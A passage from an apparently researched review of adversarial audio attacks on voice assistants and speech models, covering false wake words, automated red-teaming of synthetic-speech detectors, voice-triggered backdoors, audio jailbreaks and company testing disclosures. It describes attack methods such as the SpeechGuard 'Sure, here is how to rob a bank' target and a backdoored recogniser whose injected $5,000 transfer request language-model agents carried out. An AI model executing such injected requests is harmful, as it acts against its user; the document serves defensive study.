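*FakeWake* (2021) used whole words instead of small perturbations, with a generator that searched for innocent-sounding words that would wake an assistant. The paper proposes ways to strengthen detectors against such words, and reports that the strengthened detectors performed better overall on their original training datasets. If so, making a detector reject false wake words need not reduce its ordinary accuracy. A manufacturer would still have to search for words that wake the strengthened detector, because an attacker could do the same.

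False wake words were still a problem for commercial products in 2023, when Wang and colleagues found the invented words, described earlier, that woke Alexa and Siri. Similar words woke Google's assistant every time and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. The researchers think Alexa was particularly vulnerable because its wake word is short, which leaves more room for similar-sounding words. These results do not show whether retraining works, because the researchers did not know whether the companies had tried it.

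A detector retrained to reject all words very similar to the wake phrase may also reject the phrase itself when an owner says it in an unfamiliar accent. Developers should therefore check for missed wake phrases across many voices, as well as for false alarms.

*A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) suggests a way to find words that might falsely trigger a device without playing thousands of words to it. The method represents words by how they sound and estimates how often each word would be confused with the wake phrase. Developers could then fine-tune the detector on the most confusable words. The paper proposes this as a future use and does not test it. It also notes that a detector's actual performance depends heavily on its design and training, so a general list of confusable words could miss failures specific to one product.

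### FoeGlass and synthetic-speech detectors

An assistant could use a synthetic-speech detector to reject commands in a cloned voice. In *FoeGlass*, Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues (2026) built an automated red team for such detectors, then tested whether retraining the detectors on its findings improved them. The researchers came from Michigan State University and Reality Defender, a company that works on detecting synthetic media.

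FoeGlass does not add a perturbation to the sound. A language model writes a short text, a speech synthesiser reads it out, and the detector estimates how likely the recording is to be real. The language model receives that score, along with earlier successes and failures, and writes another text. To discourage repetition, FoeGlass also measures how different each new recording is from the earlier ones:

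diversity = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier recording

If the closest earlier recording has a similarity of 0.995, the diversity is 0.005. This is below the 0.01 threshold, so FoeGlass requests a recording that differs more. Comparing with the closest recording works better than using the average similarity to all earlier recordings, because a near-copy of one can still differ greatly from most of the others.

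Giving the language model feedback made some detectors miss many more synthetic recordings. One missed 17% when the model wrote texts without feedback and 74% when it received feedback. With three example texts to start from, the rate rose to 81%. Another detector's rate stayed between 9% and 12% in all three conditions.

The researchers then retrained two detectors on recordings that FoeGlass had made while attacking RawNetLite. For comparison, they also retrained both on synthetic speech made without feedback. The table shows how much ordinary synthetic speech the detectors missed afterwards. (The paper labels these figures as accuracy, but its description of them as improvements makes sense only if they are miss rates.)

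| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on ordinary synthetic speech | Retrained on FoeGlass recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNetLite | 49.6% | 29.6% | 8.2% |
| AASIST | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Retraining on the FoeGlass recordings helped more than retraining on ordinary synthetic speech, even for AASIST, a detector FoeGlass had not attacked when making them. This suggests that a company could use recordings that fooled one detector to improve another. However, there is some doubt about the AASIST test, because the paper describes it as using speech from a synthesiser called VITS, but its appendix gives a starting miss rate of 4.5% for VITS and 15.2% for a different synthesiser.

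Dehdashtian and colleagues did not run FoeGlass again on the retrained detectors, so an attacker might quickly find new texts that fool them. They also report no error rates on genuine speech after retraining. A detector that labelled every recording as fake would catch all synthetic speech but reject every real user. Many of the successful texts were casual remarks with hesitations such as "um", so a retrained detector might learn to distrust people who talk that way.

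### Poisoned training data

Retraining can also introduce new faults, especially if the recordings or the base model come from outside the company. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. For example, if a company retrains its recogniser on attack samples sent in by the public and doesn't check the senders' transcripts, a hostile sender can choose what the model learns.

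Aravindhan G and colleagues at Bosch's AIShield report that perturbing training recordings with the one-step method raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.7% to between 23% and 85%, depending on the strength of the perturbation. Perturbed data is not always harmful, since Sun and colleagues had improved their recogniser by training it on one-step examples. The labels, the strength of the perturbation and the amount of ordinary speech in the training data may explain the difference. A routine accuracy test before release would easily reveal damage on this scale.

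A backdoor is hard to notice because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors used triggers such as ultrasound, birdsong or footsteps, so the attacker had to get the right sound to the victim's device. In *You Are the Trigger*, a study from Imperial College London, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement by fine-tuning copies of several speech models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger. The versions that OpenAI, NVIDIA and other developers had released did not contain these backdoors.

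In the main experiment, the altered models replaced whatever one actor said with a fixed phrase. The researchers needed only about two minutes of real recordings of the actor, which they supplemented with cloned speech. On new recordings of the actor, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in Whisper's medium model and 97.0% in NVIDIA's Parakeet. It wrongly activated on 1.7% of other speakers' clips in Whisper and on none in Parakeet. The actor was an unusually easy target, at least for Whisper. For four other actors, the average success rate was between 50% and 68%.

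The researchers also trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcripts, which it did 93% of the time. They passed these transcripts to four language-model agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases. (The abstract gives slightly different figures.) The request looked like an ordinary one from the user, so the agents had little reason to suspect the recogniser. Showing the amount on a screen and asking the user to confirm it could prevent such a transfer.

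This attack requires more access than adding a few bad recordings to a large collection. Krčo and colleagues assume the attacker can fine-tune the model, for example as an insider, a compromised supplier or someone who controls a later training stage. But a company that downloads an altered model may struggle to detect the change. Parakeet's word error rate rose by no more than 1.6 percentage points on three standard collections, and the fixed phrase almost never appeared. Testers would probably need recordings of the target to find the backdoor, and they would not know whose voice to try.

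### What later retraining removes

Whisper lost more accuracy than Parakeet. Its word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.2% on LibriSpeech, which the researchers had used in fine-tuning, but from 6.7% to 13.2% on FLEURS, which they had not. The fixed phrase never appeared in the FLEURS transcripts, so the extra errors must come from a general loss of accuracy. A repair could cause a similar loss if it trained the model on too narrow a set of recordings. Developers should therefore test a repaired model on kinds of speech they did not use for the repair.

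Krčo and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the altered models on clean recordings with correct transcripts. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked for two of the actors.

| Clean recordings used | Whisper medium | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55%, 66% | 42%, 51% |
| Speeches from the European Parliament | 2%, 0% | 19%, 46% |
| Celebrity recordings without the target | 0%, 0% | 3%, 30% |
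| Celebrity recordings including the target | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Retraining worked very well on Whisper, even without recordings of the target, but was much less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model. For one actor, the parliamentary speeches barely weakened the backdoor, and only recordings that included her own voice removed it completely. The paper lists as a limitation that the backdoor does not survive clean fine-tuning, but its results support that claim only for Whisper. Results from just two actors also cannot show how often the backdoor would survive in other audio-language models.

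Another possible defence was to disguise the speaker's voice before recognition. This cut the attack's success rate to 13% or less in both models, and one method, which regenerated the speech in a different voice, almost eliminated the effect. The researchers then adapted the attack by including disguised recordings of the target in the fine-tuning data. This raised the success rate on disguised speech to between 53% and 99%.

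## What companies disclose about testing and fixes

A company that makes a voice assistant can attack it with full access, fix it and attack it again without outsiders knowing. The lack of a published record is therefore weak evidence that a company did not run a test, although a published record is good evidence that it did. For each record, it helps to ask whether the testers used adversarial audio, what they found, and whether the company changed a product as a result.

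Many company records describe tests that use speech but not adversarial audio. To test spoken content, testers check whether the model refuses a harmful request that has been read aloud or synthesised. Tests of perturbed sound keep the words the same and alter the signal. Good results on spoken content don't guarantee good results on perturbed sound, as Feng and colleagues showed with their signal search.

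### SpeechGuard

Amazon's researchers have published one detailed test of perturbed audio. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) attacked audio-language models they had trained at AWS AI Labs. Like Google Brain's attack on Lingvo, this was research on the company's own models, not a test of a product.

The researchers connected a speech encoder with 300 million parameters to one of two openly available language models, Flan-T5 or Mistral. They trained only the connecting layers and some small adapters, using about 150 hours of synthetic spoken instructions paired with written answers. Part of this data taught the models to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained five versions and attacked four, two built on each language model.

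The test questions came from a public list of harmful questions in 12 categories, including fraud and physical harm. The researchers kept the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. Fifteen American English speakers read these aloud, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates.

The attack tries to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. If the question asks for a tutorial on robbing a bank, the target is "Sure, here is how to rob a bank", and a model that starts this way tends to continue. The program repeats the one-step gradient method up to 100 times and changes each sample by 0.00001 at every step.

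The researchers set no separate limit on the perturbation, but these settings prevent any sample from changing by more than 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, that is about 33 units of 16-bit audio.

Another language model, Claude 2.1, judged the answers. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was both harmful and relevant to the question. Relevance matters because speech models sometimes mishear a question and answer a different one.

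Attackers with full access to the model succeeded on 93% to 97% of recordings in the main results, and the paper's summary gives an average of 90%. The perturbation was 62 to 68 dB weaker than the speech, or less than a millionth of its power. Peri and colleagues call it barely perceptible, which is very plausible at that level, though they report no listening test. Random noise succeeded at most 7.3% of the time.

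These rates cover only the recordings that each model had handled safely before the attack. One of the Mistral versions gave unsafe answers to about 16% of the recordings even without an attack.

The sounds worked much less often on models they hadn't been built for, at about 10% of the time on average. Between pairs of the team's own models, the success rate ranged from 0% to 19.5%, even though the models had similar training data and methods. The researchers also tried the sounds on SpeechGPT, a public model from another team. They worked 6.3% or 10.4% of the time, depending on which model they had been built for. Random noise worked more often, at 20.3% or 22.2% of the time.

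Noise, however, had three tries on each recording and counted as successful if any of them worked. If the tries were independent, a total success rate of 20% to 22% corresponds to 7% or 8% per try, about the same as for the transferred sounds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the computed perturbation had any effect on SpeechGPT beyond that of random noise.

### Amazon's noise defence

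Peri and colleagues considered adversarial training too resource-intensive for large language models, so they instead added white noise to the recording before the model received it, hoping to drown out the perturbation. The table shows the results for the three models on which they also measured how much the noise worsened results for ordinary users. Noise levels are given as signal-to-noise ratios, so 30 dB means much stronger noise than 60 dB.

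| Model | Attack success, no noise | With 60 dB noise | With 30 dB noise | Useful answers, no noise | With 60 dB noise | With 30 dB noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| Mistral with extra safety training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 81% | 73% | 69% |

Even very faint noise stopped most of the attacks. It also led the models to give 7 to 12 fewer useful answers out of 100, though the researchers conclude that it has little effect on their helpfulness. The stronger noise removed more than a quarter of the Flan-T5 model's useful answers. Noise at 60 dB reduced the Mistral model's useful answers about as much as noise with a thousand times the power, so some of the loss may come from chance variation in the answers or the scoring.

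The team then attacked the defence at its strongest noise setting, 24 dB, using the Flan-T5 model. This adaptive attack succeeded 68.2% of the time, but it needed a perturbation with 100,000 times as much power as without the defence, only 10 dB weaker than the speech instead of 60 dB. People would almost certainly hear that, but a user attempting a spoken jailbreak, the threat in this study, has no reason to keep the perturbation quiet. The researchers stopped after 100 steps and acknowledge that a more persistent attacker could succeed more often.

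The paper shows that Amazon had people who could run such tests in 2024, the year before it launched Alexa+, but it does not report that Amazon used these models or the noise defence in Alexa or any other product. Peri and colleagues withheld their models and training data because of concerns about misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same systems.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that takes in and produces speech directly. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions between March and June 2024. The first ten testers had an early version that could handle only a single exchange. In the last of four phases, 65 testers held live conversations through the iPhone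 app, a setup close to the finished product.

Testing led to some fixes whose effects were measured. For example, OpenAI trained its model to refuse when a user asks it to identify a private person by voice. The early model refused correctly 83% of the time, and the released one 98% of the time. Accuracy on permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, also rose from 70% to 83%. This disclosure is useful because it includes the fault, the fix, and before-and-after results for both harmful and harmless requests.

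For its main safety test, OpenAI converted existing written test questions to synthetic speech and scored the text of the answers. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with text and 93% with audio. Its behaviour also stayed consistent across 27 English voices from many countries. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of actual use.

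The card contains much less about perturbed sound. OpenAI reports that, before release, testers found "anecdotal evidence" that poor-quality audio, background noise and echoes made the model's safeguards less reliable. Interrupting the model while it was speaking had a similar effect. OpenAI gives no failure rates and documents no completed fix. It lists the problem among those for which safeguards were still at an early stage or in development.

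At least one outside tester also tried more deliberate audio attacks. ControlPlane, a security company, reports that one of its staff worked on audio-based prompt injection and the misuse of synthetic voices in GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card gives no success rate for audio-based injection, so we know only that someone tried it.

GPT-4o's safeguards also included a moderation model that checked transcripts of what the user and the assistant said. This kind of check should help against attacks like the one in *SpeechGuard*, because the harmful question is still in the recording and a separate recogniser would probably transcribe it. It should help less against ARENA's tests, where the words are harmless by themselves, or against AudioHijack, where the recording may sound like an ordinary meeting.

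### OpenAI's voice models in 2026

OpenAI's more recent documents report better tests of spoken content but add little about perturbed audio. In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that developers can connect to tools such as calendars. The release announcement, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), describes classifiers that monitor live sessions and can halt them. It reports no tests with perturbed audio, though product announcements rarely include them.

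GPT-Realtime-2 can announce what it is doing, with phrases such as "checking your calendar". OpenAI presents this as a way to keep conversations responsive, but it might also help users notice an attack. Someone who had asked only for a summary of a recording might be suspicious on hearing that phrase. However, an attacker who controls the model's reply might be able to suppress the announcement.

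OpenAI published its *GPT-Live System Card* in July 2026. GPT-Live-1, which can listen while it speaks, replaced the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI tested both the old and new models with recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and with synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases. The table shows some of the larger model's scores, where 1 is best.

| Subject | Users' recordings, old model | Users' recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
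|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Using real recordings is a clear improvement on the GPT-4o tests. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that the old models had handled poorly, which favours the new ones. A different model will tend to do better on questions chosen because one model got them wrong, even if the two are equally safe overall. OpenAI warns that the scores don't represent everyday performance. It also mentions transcribing users' recordings before generating the responses, so it's unclear whether the models received the original sound in that test.

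Internal and outside red teams tested GPT-Live before it had any safety training, and twice more as OpenAI improved it. They worked without the finished product's filters, so they were testing the model's own behaviour. OpenAI lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the subjects the teams covered, but doesn't define the term or give a separate result for it. The term could mean anything from background noise to sounds computed with gradients.

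OpenAI concludes that the later rounds confirmed its repairs were robust. It names sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm as priorities for repair, all of which are matters of content. The card therefore suggests that OpenAI tested perturbed sound in some form, but outsiders cannot judge from it how well the model resisted. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, so the July results may not apply to the current version.

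The July card also describes limits on what a successful attack could do. At launch, GPT-Live could not run code and had little access to tools except through other OpenAI models, whose own safeguards apply to that work. These limits are valuable because they don't depend on recognising the adversarial sound.

### Google's and Amazon's model cards

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a model for live voice conversation. Google DeepMind says it carried out automated tests, human tests and red-teaming, but does not describe what the red team did with sound. The card's numerical results are for capabilities. On a test of chains of tool calls for travel booking, for example, the model scored 90.8%, compared with 71.5% for a version from December 2025. Google synthesised the requests from text, so this too tests spoken content. The improvement makes the assistant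 more useful, but an attacker who gets an instruction through can also expect the model to carry it out more reliably.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers translation and transcription models. The company warns that the translation model may not ignore all background noise and may struggle to identify the language when people speak with a non-native accent. An attacker might exploit a weakness in language detection, as Olivier and Raj did with Whisper, but the company reports no test of this in the card.

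Both cards refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which the audio models are built, for more on risks. They also assess extreme risks and conclude that the audio models are unlikely to reach Google's danger thresholds because they are less capable than other Gemini models. That reasoning does not apply to adversarial audio, because a less capable model may be just as easy to fool.

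Amazon's Nova family includes speech models called Sonic. Amazon describes the first, Nova Sonic, as a single model that handles both speech and text. AWS says Nova 2 Sonic launched on 2 December 2025. Amazon reports that its own staff, outside companies and automated systems red-team its frontier models, and that it uses the results to improve the models or the tests. This account covers safety, security, privacy, fairness and truthfulness, and is not specific to audio.

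Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, from Amazon and Chatterbox Labs, describe repeated safety tests of Nova 2 models during development, so that the developers could act on the findings before the models were complete. This is good practice for repairing faults and would suit adversarial audio well. The Nova 2 family includes a speech model, but the tests may have used mostly text.

None of this shows how Amazon tested Alexa+ as a product. Alexa+ also depends on wake-word detection, account permissions, and connections to shops and smart-home devices, and testing a language model might not reveal weaknesses in these parts. A weakness in the model may also be harmless if the product always asks for confirmation before it spends money.

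### Television advertisements and accidental orders

The best-known incidents with voice assistants involved ordinary speech. In one report in the AI Incident Database, a six-year-old in Dallas talked to her family's new Echo Dot, and her parents later received confirmation of an order for a $170 dollhouse and four pounds of biscuits. In January 2017, a San Diego television presenter told the story on air and said a phrase like the girl's request. Some viewers then complained that their devices had tried to order dollhouses.

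An author caused a similar problem as a joke when he asked Alexa to order copies of *The Fault in Our Stars* and at least a handful of other people's devices responded, according to Popular Science's *How to keep your kid from ordering four pounds of cookies*. The magazine recommends requiring a code for purchases. Children can still trigger unwanted orders with the newer assistant, Alexa+. A Tom's Guide writer discovered this when hers ordered something called the "Extreme Fart Extension" through it.

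In April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered Google's assistant with a television advertisement. An actor asked the assistant what the Whopper burger was, and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article about it. Within about three hours, Google had stopped its devices from responding to the advertisement, though they still answered the same question from a person in the room. Burger King then broadcast altered versions that worked again. Google had blocked particular recordings, but its devices could still be given commands through a loudspeaker.

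Viewers heard the same words that the devices recognized, so these sounds were not adversarial audio in the sense used here. The incidents still show that a broadcast can reach thousands of devices at once and that some of them will act on it.

In 2019, shortly before showing an Alexa advertisement during the Super Bowl, Amazon described how it keeps its devices from responding to such advertisements. It uses acoustic fingerprinting, which reduces a recording to a compact pattern of bits based on how its energy changes across frequencies and over time. When a device detects its wake word, it compares the sound with stored fingerprints and ignores it if one matches closely enough.

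Suppose a hypothetical fingerprint has 1,000 bits. An unrelated sound would differ from it in about 500 bits by chance, while a copy of the advertisement played in a noisy living room might differ in 200. If the device ignored sounds that differed in fewer than 350 bits, it would ignore the advertisement and still respond to its owner. If the bits were independent, the number of differences for an unrelated sound would have a standard deviation of about 16, so it would almost never fall below 350.

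Amazon can store fingerprints of its own advertisements before they air, but not of a talk show. Its servers therefore also look for matching audio from several devices at the same time, since different households are unlikely to produce identical sounds. Amazon estimated that this check stops as many as 80% to 90% of devices from responding to a broadcast it has not seen before. The system may act too late to stop the first devices from responding.

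Fingerprinting should also work against hidden commands in a broadcast, because it does not depend on the recogniser understanding the sound correctly. It offers much less protection against a sound made for one victim and played once. An attacker who knows the method could also vary the sound between copies, as Burger King did.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious use of adversarial audio against a voice assistant, which is mildly reassuring because the techniques have been public for about ten years. Attackers may have easier options, such as plain synthetic speech or stolen passwords. But victims would also have trouble identifying such an attack, because the assistant's history would show an ordinary command and the owner might blame a child, the television or a bug.

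### How companies handle reported faults

Most documented repairs to voice assistants began with a report from outside the company. In coordinated disclosure, researchers describe the fault to the company privately and agree on a period for it to prepare a fix before they publish. The company reproduces the fault, decides how serious it is, and may release an update. A CVE number lets other people refer to the same fault, but the entry may not make clear which repairs the company released, as with the entry for Alexa versus Alexa.

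This process works best when a fault is in a numbered version of a product, but a company can change a model on its servers at any time without telling anyone. In 2019, Chen and colleagues' hidden commands stopped working on Siri within six months, and outsiders could only guess why. A company may also block the particular sounds in a report without fixing the underlying weakness, and researchers would discover this only by creating new sounds.

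AudioHijack also raises the question of who should make the repair. Microsoft pointed to protections that developers can add around the model, so each developer may have to decide whether to add them. A researcher who reports a fault in an openly released model cannot make everyone who downloaded it install a new version.

OpenAI has given a more informative account of repairs in an area unrelated to audio. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against the jailbreaks the institute had found. A similar account for adversarial audio would let readers see which tests led to which repairs.

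Companies also pay for some reports of faults through bug bounties, but the rules determine which faults people look for. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of a model's answers. Google's 2025 rules for its AI products also exclude ordinary jailbreaks but cover attacks in which a third party makes the AI act against its user. One of Google's examples is a hidden instruction that causes Google Home to unlock a door. Under rules like Google's, a researcher could expect a reward for a successful auditory prompt injection but probably not for a spoken jailbreak.

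Amazon also has security requirements for other manufacturers that build Alexa into their products, and an approved laboratory assesses the devices. These requirements mainly cover conventional security, such as encrypted connections, software updates and protection of stored keys, so a device could meet all of them and still respond to an ultrasonic command. They still matter, because an attacker who can install software on a speaker doesn't need adversarial audio.

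### What NIST and MITRE provide

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. NIST asks anyone describing an attack to identify the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge of the model, and the stage at which the attack takes place. A hidden command against Whisper is an evasion attack, because the attacker alters an input to a finished model. Auditory prompt injection is a form of indirect prompt injection, and the voice-triggered backdoor in *You Are the Trigger* is a form of poisoning. NIST also advises developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks.

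MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used or demonstrated against AI systems. A company can use the catalogue to check how each technique might apply to its assistant. ATLAS separates attacks that use the model itself from those that use a substitute or repeated queries, and it has entries for attacks through the physical environment. It also lists countermeasures, including limits on queries, adversarial training and detectors for suspicious inputs.

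These documents help a company plan its tests and describe them consistently. Neither is a certificate, and neither specifies how many sounds to play, which rooms to use or what success rate is acceptable. If a company says it "followed" either document, readers still need to know what it tested and what the results were.

### How much a clean release test proves

Suppose, as an invented example, that a manufacturer has repaired a smart speaker and wants to know whether hidden commands in music can still open a door. Its testers build 300 new sounds against the repaired recogniser, play each one once under conditions drawn at random from those they expect in customers' homes, and record no successes. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is:

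(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

| Independent trials with no success | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
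| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

An attack success rate of 1% may be too high for a command that opens a door. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a broadcast that reached 100,000 devices would open about 1,000 doors. The manufacturer could reduce the harm by requiring confirmation on a phone.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If the testers had played ten sounds 30 times each, and each sound either always worked or never did, the 300 plays would provide only ten independent results, and the true share of working sounds could be as high as 26%. Similarly, playing all the sounds in one room would reveal little about other rooms.

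Even 300 independent trials apply only to the kind of attack tested. They can't be used to estimate how often ultrasound, a better-optimised sound, or an attacker who has studied the repair would succeed. The manufacturer could report "no successes in 300 trials of hidden commands in music, built with full access to the repaired recogniser", along with the rooms, distances and software version. Calling the speaker "secure against adversarial audio" would claim much more than the test showed.
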